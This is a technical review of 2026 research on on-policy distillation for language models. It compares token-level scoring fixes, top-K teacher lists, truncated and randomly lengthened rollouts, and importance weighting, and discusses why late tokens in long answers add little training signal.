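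Setting the generation software to stop at either end token made almost no difference, because the scores stayed the same. Adding up the probabilities of all the end tokens before comparing the models worked much better. Suppose the student gives its own end token 0.8, while the teacher gives that token 0.0001 and the other end token 0.85. The student's token scores −8.99 on its own, but adding the probabilities first changes the score to ln(0.8501/0.8), or +0.06.

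This correction does not always prevent long answers. In a run that started from an early checkpoint of K2-Horizon, another model, answers grew long again late in training even after the student had learned the teacher's end token.

Yang and colleagues doubt that full-vocabulary scoring would solve the problem, though they did not test it. The gradient of the reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so a token with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ contributes almost nothing. The forward KL avoids this because it averages over the teacher's probabilities instead. Strauss and colleagues found that a student trained with forward KL could learn programming interfaces published after the model's release, while one trained with reverse KL struggled to learn them.

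### Comparing the models over the teacher's top tokens

The repair that Fu and colleagues propose keeps token-level training but replaces the single sampled token with a list. At each position:

1. The program takes the K tokens to which the teacher gives the highest probabilities. The main experiments use K = 32.
2. It rescales the teacher's probabilities for these tokens so that they add up to 1, and does the same with the student's.
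3. It computes the reverse KL between the two rescaled distributions and trains the student to reduce it.

The student also generates its rollouts with top-p sampling, choosing only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of its probability. This avoids the occasional very unlikely token that sends an answer off course. The team also tried masking, which leaves problematic special tokens out of training.

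The loss ignores how much probability the student puts on tokens outside the list. Suppose K is 2 and the teacher gives its two most likely tokens 0.6 and 0.3, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.1 and puts the other 0.7 on a third token. After rescaling, both models have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the loss is zero and the student learns nothing. With sampled-token scoring, the student would sample the third token 70% of the time and be penalized heavily for it. A list of 32 tokens makes such a large omission less likely but does not rule it out.

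Rescaling is still necessary, because training quickly collapsed without it. *ResOPD* (2026) suggests that this happens because a loss without rescaling can raise the probability of every token not on the list. *ResOPD* instead keeps the remaining probability as one extra item and uses the sampled token to correct the error, which gives the full-vocabulary gradient on average.

The repair may work partly because it ignores tokens outside the teacher's list. A token that the student writes because its tokenizer differs from the teacher's will often be missing from that list, so it no longer incurs a huge penalty. The list seems less likely to help inside a loop, because both models put nearly all their probability on the next repeat, and comparing 32 tokens then gives a value near zero, just as comparing one does. If the repair protects against loops, it more likely does so by keeping the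 student from entering them.

### How much the repair adds

Fu and colleagues trained the student on mathematics alone and on a mixture of mathematics and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks carried out through text. The mathematics scores are averages over five tests.

| Training | Mathematics, trained alone | Mathematics, mixed training | ALFWorld, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 28.2 | 21.9 |
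| Sampled token | 36.4 | 34.8 | 90.6 |
| Sampled token, masked | 40.7 | 36.6 | 93.8 |
| Top-K repair | 41.7 | 41.7 | 95.3 |
| Top-K repair, masked | 41.5 | 38.6 | 97.7 |

In the mathematics-only runs, the full repair gained 5.3 points over sampled-token scoring. Masking alone gained 4.3 without changing how many tokens the teacher scores. The remaining 1-point gain is weak evidence that the list helps. Compared with masked sampled-token training, the full repair did better on only one of the five tests, AIME 2025, where it solved 8 of the 30 problems instead of 5, and it did slightly worse on three others.

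The evidence for the repair is stronger in mixed training. The repair raised the average by 6.9 points, which is the 19.8% relative improvement in the paper's abstract, while masking alone raised it by 1.8. More than half of the 6.9 comes from six extra problems solved on AIME 2024, but the student also improved from 74.8% to 82.0% on MATH500, a much larger test. Adding masking to the repair unexpectedly lowered the average by 3.1 points, mostly because the student solved four fewer AIME 2024 problems, which gives some idea of how much chance can move these averages.

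The comparison also mixes two changes, since the sampled-token runs in the table did not use top-p sampling. A separate test on AIME 2024, with 32 attempts at each problem, takes them apart:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sampled token | 20.4% |
| Sampled token with top-p | 21.6% |
| Top-K list | 17.7% |
| Top-K list with top-p | 23.6% |

On its own, the list performed worse than the method it was meant to improve, but with top-p sampling in both runs, it performed 2 points better. Fu and colleagues report no run that combines sampled-token scoring with both masking and top-p, which would be the fairest comparison.

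### Why the Tsinghua team saw no difference

Li and colleagues compared sampled-token scoring with lists of 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens. Only the one-token list did clearly worse, and going beyond four tokens brought almost no further gain. The one-token list always used the student's top-ranked token, so the signal became unstable because a small change in the student could change which token ranked first. A sampled token is drawn according to the student's probabilities, so over many rollouts sampling covers all the likely options.

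Some of the conflict comes from a difference between the teachers. Li's teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was produced by training the student itself with reinforcement learning. The two models therefore split text into tokens the same way and probably use special tokens similarly, which left little mismatch for a list to hide. Fu's teacher had learned a new style of reasoning from written solutions, and the large effect of masking special tokens shows that they distorted its scores.

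The two teams also tested different lists, Li's made up of the student's top tokens and Fu's of the teacher's. In Li's successful runs, the tokens that both models ranked in their top 16 held 97–99% of the probability. The student's list therefore left out very little, so its gradient should have been close to the full-vocabulary gradient, which sampled tokens also give on average. Li and colleagues were in effect comparing a noisy and a less noisy estimate of nearly the same gradient. A teacher's list can leave out tokens that the student uses often, which changes what the student learns as well as how noisy the gradient is.

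Fu's tests of other lists support this only in part. In mathematics-only training, a list of the student's top tokens plus the sampled one averaged 41.9, practically the same as the teacher's list. In mixed training it averaged 28.4, while the teacher's list scored 41.7. Adding the sampled token to the teacher's list lowered the mixed score to 26.9, below that of the untrained student, but raised the mathematics-only average to 42.9, so it is unclear whether the excluded tokens were doing harm. Two versions designed to remove the bias did no better than the teacher's list in either setting.

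Other experiments mostly support Li's findings on lists, but not on noise. Oh and colleagues found that a list of the student's top tokens improved little on sampled-token scoring, whereas full-vocabulary training did help. The noise of a single token evidently does some harm, and a student's list can omit more than it did in Li's runs. In small tests with a number puzzle, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found the same overall patterns with sampled and full-vocabulary KL.

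One of Fu's results does not fit the mismatched-token explanation. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning from the student's starting model, much as in Li's experiment. The repair still raised the success rate from 50.0% to 57.8%. But only the repaired run used top-p sampling, so some of that gain may come from better rollouts instead of better scores.

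## Training on only the early part of each answer

If a teacher's scores are least useful late in a long answer, a developer can collect scores for only the early part, which also saves the time needed to generate the rest. Several teams tested this in 2026, and on mathematics problems a student often learned as much from the first few thousand tokens of each answer as from the whole answer.

### Why an unfinished answer is enough

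Training on outcomes requires a final answer to check. If generation stops 1,500 tokens into a 10,000-token solution, there is usually nothing to grade, so every rollout gets a reward of zero. OPD avoids this problem because a token's score doesn't depend on what the student writes afterwards, as Chen, Chen and colleagues prove in *Flash-OPD* (2026).

Cutting rollouts short suits the token-level version of OPD because the remaining tokens keep the same scores. In the answer "Add first: 20", the token-level scores of "Add" and "first" are −0.69 and −2.30, whether or not the program stops the student after "first". At the sequence level, stopping there would change the score of "Add" from −2.65 to −2.99, because it would no longer include the small positive scores of the last two tokens.

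Training software commonly averages the loss over the tokens it keeps, so each of the two remaining tokens would have a weight of one half instead of one quarter.

### A fixed cut and a growing horizon

Zhang, Chai and colleagues, who had modelled late scores as increasingly noisy, tried two ways of shortening rollouts. Truncated OPD (TOPD) stops every rollout at the same length throughout training. Progressive OPD (POPD) starts with short rollouts and lengthens them, so that the limit at training step k is

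Hₖ = min(T, H₀ + ΔH × ⌊k/Δk⌋)

Here H₀ is the starting limit, T is the full limit, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The limit grows by ΔH tokens every Δk steps. The language experiments used ΔH = 9, Δk = 1 and T = 15,360. With these settings, a starting limit of 1,000 tokens, for example, would reach 1,900 after 100 steps.

The team trained two 1.5-billion-parameter students on about 17,000 competition problems, going through the set twice. Each teacher was a version of its student that had received further reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23, where the students wrote complete answers.

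| Training | Rollout limit (tokens) | R1-Distill-1.5B | Hours | OpenMath-1.5B | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollouts | 15,360 | 54.8 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 39.6 |
| POPD | growing | 55.1 | 10.1 | 73.5 | 10.0 |
| TOPD, 50% | 7,680 | 55.1 | 18.1 | 73.7 | 20.0 |
| TOPD, 25% | 3,840 | 55.0 | 10.2 | 73.9 | 10.4 |
| TOPD, 10% | 1,536 | 53.3 | 5.3 | 74.1 | 5.2 |

With R1-Distill-1.5B, cutting rollouts to 25% of full length matched full rollouts in about a third of the time. Cutting to 10% was faster still but lost 1.5 points, mostly on AMC23, where accuracy fell from 80.7% to 76.6%. With OpenMath-1.5B, cutting to 10% gave the best result, but all five averages were within 1.1 points of one another, which is good evidence that the shorter rollouts did no harm but only weak evidence that they helped.

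The percentages are of the length limit, not of each answer's length. Cui and colleagues found that R1-Distill-1.5B wrote about 11,000 tokens per AIME problem before training, so the first 1,536 tokens make up about 14% of an answer that long.

POPD probably never got close to full rollouts in these runs. If each step used 64 problems, two passes through the data would take about 530 steps and raise the length limit by only about 4,800 tokens. Training also took almost the same time as with the 25% cut, which suggests that the rollouts were short on average. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether finishing training on full-length answers helps, which is the main reason to prefer POPD to a fixed cut.

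Zhang and colleagues also tested whether short rollouts were enough because a good opening puts the student on a path it can already complete. When the untrained student continued from openings the teacher had written, its accuracy on AIME 2024 improved modestly, by far less than after training on cut rollouts. Once the student had trained with the 10% cut, starting from the teacher's openings made no difference to its accuracy. The team concludes that the student had learned a general way of reasoning, which it used throughout the answer.

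Short rollouts were also enough to reproduce Li's reverse experiment, in which the weaker R1-Distill-1.5B pulled JustRL-1.5B down towards its own level.

In *O2PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found another sign that training on the opening affects the rest of the answer. When they applied the loss to only the first 20% of each rollout, the overlap between the student's and teacher's top-ranked tokens rose in the other 80% too. Part of that rise may be indirect, because an opening more like the teacher's gives the teacher a more familiar prefix when it scores later tokens. That could increase the overlap even if the student's own predictions late in an answer had not changed.

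### Scoring the beginning or the end

Shortening a rollout leaves fewer scores, and all of them come from the start of the answer. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates these two effects. The student, Qwen3-0.6B, generated complete answers, and separate runs trained it on the teacher's scores for the first 30% of the tokens, the last 30%, or all of them. Training on the first 30% worked about as well as training on all the tokens, while the student learned very little from the last 30%. Both partial runs used the same share of each answer, so the number of scores cannot explain the difference between them. This design saves no generation time, because the full answer must be generated before its first 30% can be identified.

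Zhang and colleagues ran a finer version of this test, training on one 10% segment at a time. Early and middle segments helped most, while training on some later segments made the student worse.

To explain the pattern, *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* had the teacher take over the student's answers at different points. As in Li's takeover test, the teacher helped less the later it took over, and its accuracy fell quickly towards the student's. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) cautions that such a test does not show that the teacher's token scores are reliable. The student was also very weak, solving 1.5% of AIME 2024 problems before training. On hard problems, the last 30% of its answers must mostly have continued attempts that had already gone wrong. A student that is usually right might learn more from the last part of its answers.

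The teams also disagree about where the student and teacher differ most. Zhang and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the two models grew along the rollout, and took this as a sign that the late text had become unfamiliar to the teacher. Zu and colleagues, who used Qwen3 models, found the largest mismatch at the start, both before and after training. Their measure covered only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, with the probabilities rescaled, so it left out any probability the student gave to other tokens. Both teams recommend training on the opening, Zhang and colleagues because they consider the large late disagreements misleading, and Zu and colleagues because they think the student has most to learn from the early ones.

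### Weighting tokens by accumulated disagreement

A cut uses a token fully or not at all. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* proposes a gradual alternative called importance-weighted OPD (IW-OPD). It starts from the observation that training moves the student only a short distance, since the average reverse KL had fallen by only about 20% when accuracy levelled off. The paper therefore looks for the distribution q that is closest to the teacher while staying near the student:

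minimize KL(q ‖ π_T) subject to KL(q ‖ π_θ) ≤ ρ

Here π_T is the teacher, π_θ is the student, and ρ is the distance that training can cover. Adding the constraint with a multiplier λ and setting the derivative to zero gives, for each possible answer y,

log q(y) = α log π_T(y) + (1 − α) log π_θ(y) + constant

with α = 1/(1 + λ). This is the same as

q(y) ∝ π_θ(y) × [π_T(y)/π_θ(y)]^α

The best reachable distribution is therefore the student's own, with each answer reweighted according to the ratio of its probability under the teacher to its probability under the student. The paper weights each token by applying the same ratio to only the prefix before it, which gives the exponential of α times the sum of the preceding tokens' log-ratios. These log-ratios are negative on average, so the weight tends to shrink as the answer goes on.

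In a long answer it shrinks far too much. Once the log-ratios add up to −250, the weight is about one in 70 billion even with α = 0.1. In the paper's own test, these ideal weights did worse than ordinary OPD. The practical version drops the exponential, adds up the sizes of the log-ratios regardless of sign, and rescales the total within each answer:

wₜ = 1 + γ(1 − Dₜ/D_T), where Dₜ = |r₁| + … + |rₜ₋₁|

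The default value of γ is 0.5. Dₜ is the disagreement accumulated before token t, and D_T is the total before the last token. In an invented five-token answer, the weights are:

| Token | Log-ratio reward | Disagreement so far | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 1.500 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −1.20 | 0.10 | 1.475 | −1.77 |
| 3 | +0.30 | 1.30 | 1.175 | +0.35 |
| 4 | −0.40 | 1.60 | 1.100 | −0.44 |
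| 5 | −0.20 | 2.00 | 1.000 | −0.20 |

The second token, where the models disagree most, keeps almost all of its extra weight, and the tokens after it lose much of theirs. If the sum used signed values, the +0.30 would cancel part of the earlier disagreement, and the fourth token would get more weight than the third.

The practical formula keeps only the general idea of the derivation. Every token has at least its ordinary weight of 1, and the first token counts only 1.5 times as much as the last.

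The largest gains came early in training. With Qwen3-4B as the student and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, IW-OPD scored 49.3 on AIME 2025 at step 10, compared with 42.4 for ordinary OPD. The paper's abstract reports this 6.9-point gap, but it shrank to 1.7 points after both runs had converged, with scores of 49.7 and 48.0. Across three mathematics and two programming tests, IW-OPD averaged 55.5 at step 10, about the same as ordinary OPD at convergence. IW-OPD raised the final averages by 0.9 to 1.9 points across seven student–teacher pairs, a small but consistent improvement. The main results average three training runs for each method.

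Weighting tokens by each answer's own disagreement also helped more than favouring early tokens. In a separate test with Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary OPD scored 43.3 on AIME 2025, OPD with a weight that fell steadily with position scored 44.1, and IW-OPD scored 48.9. These scores evidently come from a more generous measure than the main results, where the same student scores between 17 and 19.3 on that exam.

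### Choosing the cut during training

A fixed limit applies even to answers that stay close to the teacher for thousands of tokens. In *Prune-OPD*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the length during training, based on the overlap between the student's and teacher's top-ranked tokens. The method allows longer rollouts when the overlap stays high, and when the overlap indicates severe drift, it shortens them and reduces the weight of all later scores. Yang and colleagues report that this cut training time by 37.6–68.0%, while accuracy stayed the same or often improved.

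Overlap is reasonable to monitor, because Li and colleagues found that it stagnated in failing runs and that training on the shared tokens alone worked as well as training on the full list. But overlap counts every shared token equally, regardless of its probability. Suppose both models give the same next token a probability of 0.99, but share only three of the other 15 tokens in their top 16. The overlap is 25%, which looks like drift, even though the models almost completely agree on the next token.

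*Prefix-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a month after Prune-OPD, compares it with a new method that selects whole answers. The student writes the first 128 tokens of four answers to each problem. The method ranks these openings by overlap, continues the best to 5,000 tokens, and discards the rest. It always keeps at least one answer per problem, so easy problems cannot take all the places. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with the speed-up over full rollouts of up to 7,168 tokens in brackets.

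| Student / teacher | Full rollouts | 5,000-token cut | Prune-OPD | Best half of openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-1.5B / JustRL-Nemotron-1.5B | 59.4 | 58.8 (1.4×) | 59.8 (1.6×) | 64.2 (1.6×) |
| R1-Distill-1.5B / Skywork-OR1-7B | 35.8 | 35.5 (1.2×) | 30.9 (4.9×) | 36.9 (1.6×) |
| R1-Distill-1.5B / R1-Distill-7B | 30.7 | 32.0 (1.6×) | 29.1 (3.0×) | 33.0 (1.9×) |
| R1-Distill-1.5B / JustRL-1.5B | 42.0 | 42.0 (1.4×) | 40.0 (2.4×) | 42.1 (1.8×) |
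| Qwen3-4B-Base / Qwen3-4B | 18.3 | 18.5 (1.6×) | 17.7 (4.1×) | 19.2 (2.0×) |

Prune-OPD lost accuracy in four of the five pairs. The largest loss was with the Skywork teacher, where training ran almost five times as fast but the average score fell by 4.8 points. In a later comparison by Chen and colleagues, Prune-OPD again scored below full rollouts, by 0.2 to 1.1 points in all four pairs. TOPD's fixed cut was at least as accurate as Prune-OPD in three of those pairs and trailed it by 0.03 points in the other. Developers of competing methods ran both comparisons, so Prune-OPD may not have been tuned as carefully as it could have been. Still, neither comparison gives much reason to prefer it to a fixed cut when accuracy matters most.

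Selecting openings by overlap risks training mostly on answers that need little correction. It clearly helped in the OpenMath pair, where selection gave 64.2, compared with 58.4 for keeping a random half of the answers. In the other four pairs, selection beat the plain 5,000-token cut by 0.1 to 1.5 points.

Chen and colleagues' own method, Flash-OPD, chooses a stopping point for each answer. It counts the positions where the two models share less than 70% of their top-ranked tokens and ends the answer when the count reaches 200. Training ran 2.2 to 7.5 times as fast as with full rollouts. Accuracy stayed within about half a point of full-rollout training for three model pairs and rose from 15.9 to 19.2 with Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. That model's answers tend to keep getting longer during OPD, so cutting them off may account for much of the improvement.

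### What a cut can lose

Training on too little of each answer lowers mathematics scores. When Zhao and colleagues varied the limit for R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, the average score rose from 36.7 at 1,000 tokens to 42.0 at 5,000, and a limit of 6,000 brought no further gain. This fits Li's length test on the same pair of models.

It is harder to tell whether longer cuts sacrifice skills that matter late in an answer, such as checking a result, recovering from a mistake or knowing when to stop. The tests require complete answers, and Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 31,744 tokens per answer, so a student that could no longer finish would lose points. But R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned to write complete solutions by imitating R1, so training on openings had only to preserve those skills, which is easier than teaching them. Grading only the final answer also gives no credit for verifying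 a result that was already right, so a student could check its work less often without losing many points.

Mathematics may also suit this kind of training because a long solution tends to repeat the same kinds of steps, and its first few thousand tokens probably already include some checking and backtracking. When a task has distinct phases, a student trained on only the early part gets no practice at what it must do later.

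Zhang and colleagues tested a task of this kind, in which a small model had up to 50 steps to steer a moving point around an obstacle to a target. Full rollouts and POPD both reached a 100% success rate, measured at each run's best evaluation. Training on only the first 25% of the rollout reached 93%, but training on the first 20% or 10% scored zero. When the training portion was too short, the student could learn which way to set off but not how to get past the obstacle.

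The team concludes that a permanent cut works when the target behaviour already appears in the opening, and that a growing horizon is safer when it does not. Removing only two or three steps of training caused the drop from 93% to zero, so a developer could easily set the limit in the wrong place. Agents that search, act and then verify their work seem closer to the steering task than to a mathematics problem. For such agents, *TurnOPD* (2026) describes earlier work that uses a curriculum over the length of the agent's attempts instead of a fixed length.

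## Whether late tokens are unreliable or merely redundant

A student often learns as much from the first few thousand tokens of each answer as from the whole answer. Three things could explain why the later tokens add so little. The teacher's scores for them may be unreliable, because it judges unfamiliar text badly. The scores may carry little information, because the student and teacher already agree on most late tokens. Or the scores may be reliable but redundant, because they repeat what the student has already learned from earlier tokens.

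The remedy depends on why training on late tokens helps so little. If their scores are unreliable, a developer needs a better teacher or an earlier cutoff. If the scores carry almost no signal, the developer needs to find the few tokens that are still informative. If the scores are redundant, they do no harm, so the developer could train on them only occasionally, which saves time and still gives the student some practice late in an answer.

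### Replaying one problem

Yao and colleagues argue that late tokens are redundant. They used the student and teacher from Li's main experiments, R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B. Comparing long and short rollouts is normally difficult because the student changes during training and starts to write different text. The team therefore had the student write 64 solutions to one problem before training, then reused those solutions throughout. The problem was to find the sum of 1/(2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all non-negative integers a, b and c where a + b + c is even. The student had solved it in four of eight attempts.

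The team trained six students, each on the first 128, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 7,168 tokens of these solutions, and tested them on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. Training on more than 1,024 tokens brought only marginal gains. The training loss fell quickly for all six, so the students with longer limits had not simply failed to learn.

All three explanations could produce this result. The team's next test kept the number of scored tokens equal and changed only their position. It used solutions with at least 4,096 tokens and divided the first 4,096 tokens of each into four blocks. The team trained a separate student on each block for 250 updates, keeping the earlier tokens as context but leaving them out of the loss. They then measured how much the disagreement between each student and the teacher, defined as the average absolute log-ratio, had fallen in every block.

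| Tokens used in training | Accuracy | Fall in 1–1,024 | Fall in 1,025–2,048 | Fall in 2,049–3,072 | Fall in 3,073–4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,024 | 56.5% | 92.7% | 63.9% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 54.4% | 66.8% | 92.2% | 65.3% | 59.9% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 55.4% | 60.5% | 70.4% | 92.0% | 65.8% |
| 3,073–4,096 | 52.6% | 54.2% | 66.1% | 67.2% | 91.7% |

Training on any block removed about half or more of the disagreement in the others, which is strong evidence of overlap. The text never changed, so a better opening cannot explain this result. In all six pairs of blocks, training on the later block reduced disagreement in the earlier one more than the reverse. Training on late tokens therefore provided more of the benefit of training on early tokens than early tokens did of late ones.

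Yao and colleagues conclude that the results rule out a simple "weak late-token" explanation. The results show that the last block contained something to learn, but not that it was worth learning, because disagreement falls whether the student learns from good or bad supervision. Only the accuracy column bears on reliability, and its evidence for a decline is weak. The gap between the first and last blocks is about 11 correct answers out of 280, and the third block did better than the second.

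The percentages also don't reflect how much disagreement each block had initially. The optimizer, AdamW, largely rescales small gradients to a standard size, so a block with weak scores can still train a student well on its own. In ordinary training, stronger scores elsewhere in the answer could outweigh its scores.

### What the gradients share

To explain the overlap, the team compared the directions in which different parts of an answer push the student's parameters. It took one rollout from each of many problems, divided the first 4,096 tokens into 32 blocks, and computed each block's average gradient before training. Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Across all pairs of blocks, it averaged 0.53 in mathematics and 0.68 in programming, with minimums of 0.18 and 0.19.

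Each block's gradient can be written as

gₖ = ḡ + δₖ

where ḡ is the average over all blocks and δₖ is the part specific to block k. In an invented example with two parameters, one block has the gradient (3, 1) and another (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8. The shared part is (3, 0), and the specific parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Either block alone supplies the full push of 3 on the first parameter, so adding the other block mostly repeats it.

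The specific parts of the gradients could reflect something useful about a particular stage of an answer, or they could just reflect which rollouts were sampled. To test this, the team split the rollouts of the replayed problem into two groups and compared the specific parts at the same position in each group. Their similarity was 0.79 for the first 128 tokens but averaged only 0.07 beyond 1,024 tokens, where the complete gradients still had a similarity of 0.56.

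Part of the reason is that rollouts progress at different speeds. At around token 1,800, the model was still reorganizing its argument in one rollout but had finished checking the correct answer in another. The same position can therefore need different corrections in different rollouts.

The late corrections may still be useful despite a similarity of only 0.07, because each group had at most 32 rollouts, which leaves a lot of noise. If the noise is independent between rollouts, a similarity of 0.07 means that about 7% of the squared size of the specific part is stable, and ten times as many rollouts would raise the similarity to about 0.43. The shared direction could consist largely of a preference for a certain style or for shorter reasoning, rather than anything specific to mathematics.

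### A random horizon for each batch

The remedy that Yao and colleagues propose is to vary the length of the rollouts at random. Before each update, the program draws one limit for the whole batch from the multiples of 1,024 up to 7,168, with

P(limit ≥ k × 1,024) = k^(−α)

With α = 0, every update uses full-length rollouts. With α = 1, half of the updates stop at 1,024 tokens, one in seven continues to 7,168, and the average limit is 2,655. All rollouts in a batch share a limit, so one long rollout cannot delay the others. The table gives results for mathematics after training on about 18,000 problems.

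| α | Average limit | Updates at full length | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,168 | 100% | 62.5% | 175 |
| 1 | 2,655 | 14.3% | 63.2% | 177 |
| 1.5 | 1,928 | 5.4% | 58.9% | 165 |
| 5 | 1,062 | 0.006% | 58.2% | 163 |

With α = 1, each update took about 45% of the usual time, and the student did as well as with full rollouts. Setting α = 5, which amounts to a fixed cut at 1,024 tokens, lowered the student's score by 4.3 points. The replay test had suggested that little was left to learn beyond that length, so its result on one problem evidently doesn't carry over to ordinary training. Li and colleagues also found that a limit of 1,000 tokens was too short for this student and teacher.

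Random limits give early tokens much more weight than late ones. If every rollout reaches its limit, then with α = 1 the first 1,024 tokens get 65% of the total weight and the last 1,024 get 2%, compared with 14% each in full-length training. The team proves that this imbalance leaves the shared part of the gradient unchanged and distorts only the specific parts. In the two-parameter example, equal weights give an average gradient of (3, 0), while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (3, 0.8).

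The distortion appears to matter more for some tasks than others. In programming, α = 0.5 worked slightly better than α = 1 and took 60% of the usual time. In an experiment with separate teachers for mathematics, programming and following instructions, the same setting again took 60% of the time. It matched full rollouts in programming but scored 2.8 points lower on AMC 2023 and 4.4 points lower on AIME 2025.

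These results don't establish that late tokens are redundant. Training on them less often would also make sense if their scores were unreliable or carried almost no information.

### Scores with little information

*Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* supports the explanation that late scores carry little information. Its teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was far stronger than its 1.7-billion-parameter student. In one example answer, the correlation between the two models' log-probabilities rose from −0.09 early to 0.93 later, as both came to rely on the same long prefix. Over 500 problems, the scores varied less towards the end, but for a student already trained with on-policy distillation, their average stayed near −0.3.

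The student learns almost nothing from an average score of −0.3 if every likely token gets that same score. Suppose the student gives "first" a probability of 0.6 and "the" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.444 and 0.296 and puts the rest on tokens the student almost never writes. Both tokens score −0.30. Training on a sampled "first" lowers the probability of "first", and training on a sampled "the" raises it. Over many rollouts, the two effects cancel.

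To find where the scores stop being informative, the paper takes the student's four most likely tokens at each position and measures the gap between the teacher's two highest scores among them. It averages this gap over sentences, looks for a lasting drop, and removes all tokens after the drop from the loss. Half of the drops came within the first 13% of the answer.

| Training | Average on five mathematics tests |
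|---|---|
| Full answers | 36.8 |
| Best fixed cut (4,096 tokens) | 39.4 |
| The same stopping points, shuffled between answers | 38.0 |
| Stopping at each answer's own drop | 40.1 |

Matching the stopping point to the answer scored 2.1 points higher than shuffling the stopping points, which suggests that the measure detects something real. The advantage over the best fixed cut is small, and the method saves no generation time because it needs the complete answer first. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters also scored 2.3 and 2.1 points higher with this method than with training on full answers.

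However, a small gap between the teacher's top choices means that the teacher has no clear preference among them, not that its predictions match the student's. An unfamiliar prefix could equally cause this, so the stopping rule fits the explanation that late tokens are unreliable about as well as the explanation that they are redundant. In one of the paper's examples, the student had already made the essential argument, and the text after the drop mostly repeated it, with several false starts.

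In *What Shared Prefixes Hide*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each token contributes to training by multiplying the size of its log-ratio by one minus the student's probability for the token. In the earlier arithmetic example, "first" has a value of 2.30 × 0.4, or 0.92. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.999 and the teacher gives it only 0.5, the disagreement is large, but the value is only 0.69 × 0.001, or about 0.0007, because the student is almost certain of the token.

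When a 4-billion-parameter teacher was used to train a Qwen3-1.7B student, 73–75% of tokens supplied less than 0.5% of the total signal. On these tokens, either the two models nearly agreed or the student was very confident and the teacher less so. The researchers then hid about a fifth of the student's earlier reasoning from the student during the update, while the teacher still saw the full text. This raised the same tokens' share of the signal to 16–23%. Training this way raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 28.3 to 32.8, and two repeat runs gave similar results.

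Hiding text creates some of this signal artificially, since a student with less information will disagree more with its teacher. The higher test scores suggest that the added signal is still useful, perhaps because it trains the student to use its earlier reasoning. But Lin and colleagues counted weak tokens over whole answers, not by position. If three quarters of tokens are weak at every stage of an answer, that doesn't explain why the student learns less from late tokens than from early ones.

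### What counts as late

The experiments disagree partly because they tested different stretches of text.

| Source | Student and teacher | Late text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B, JustRL-1.5B | Tokens 3,073–4,096, one problem | Training on it alone gave 52.6%, against 56.5% for the first block |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B, JustRL-1.5B | Single 10% segments, up to 80–90% of the answer | Some late segments made the student worse than before training |
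| *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Last 30% of each answer | Training on it alone taught very little |
| *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-30B | Everything after the drop | Leaving it out raised the average by 3.3 points |

The first two studies used the same models, so model size and choice of teacher cannot explain why they differ, but token position can. In a 10,000-token answer, the segment from 80% to 90% covers tokens 8,000 to 9,000. Yao's last block ends at token 4,096, which Zhang and colleagues would count as early or middle. Li's runs with this pair of models also became unstable only at limits of 10,000 tokens and above. Later tokens may well be redundant within the first few thousand positions and harmful beyond them.

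The choice of problems matters too. Yao and colleagues replayed a problem that their student solved half the time, so many of the late tokens belonged to sound solutions. The much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter student was probably continuing earlier mistakes by the end of most answers. Its teacher was also a larger model that had been post-trained separately, while JustRL-1.5B began as a copy of its own student, whose text may therefore be closer to what JustRL-1.5B would generate.

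A teacher can also become unreliable much earlier. In *Less is More*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had a teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, continue answers begun by a student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The teacher solved 65.3% of MATH500 problems alone but only 51.8% after 300 tokens of the student's text, barely above the student's own 51.0%. Yet training on only the first 100 tokens reduced the KL divergence at later positions by 30–40%. These results give evidence of both unreliability and redundancy. Some of the reduction could come from a change in the text itself, since the trained student wrote much shorter answers.

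Harm from late tokens is the best evidence that they are not merely redundant, because redundant tokens should waste training time without lowering accuracy. In another of Zhou's experiments, a 14-billion-parameter student started at 73.8% on MATH500. When trained on full answers, it stayed below 6% at every saved checkpoint, but it reached 75.2% when answers were cut off at 100 tokens. However, the student and teacher came from different Qwen generations and split text into tokens differently. The cutoff also removes most end tokens, so a mismatch in these could have caused the failure even if the teacher's feedback was no less reliable late in the answer.

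On balance, redundancy best explains the first few thousand tokens when the teacher is closely related to the student. Unreliability is more likely very late in an answer, or when the models are less alike. Weak scores are common, but no experiment here shows that they account for the difference between early and late tokens.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would combine Yao's frozen rollouts with a direct test of the teacher's advice. It would need hundreds of problems, answers longer than 10,000 tokens, and both a closely related and an unrelated teacher. Solved and failed answers would need separate analysis. The three explanations predict different results:

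| Test | Unreliable | Nearly empty | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a late token with the teacher's favourite and let the student finish | Success does not rise, or falls | The teacher seldom favours a different token | Success rises |
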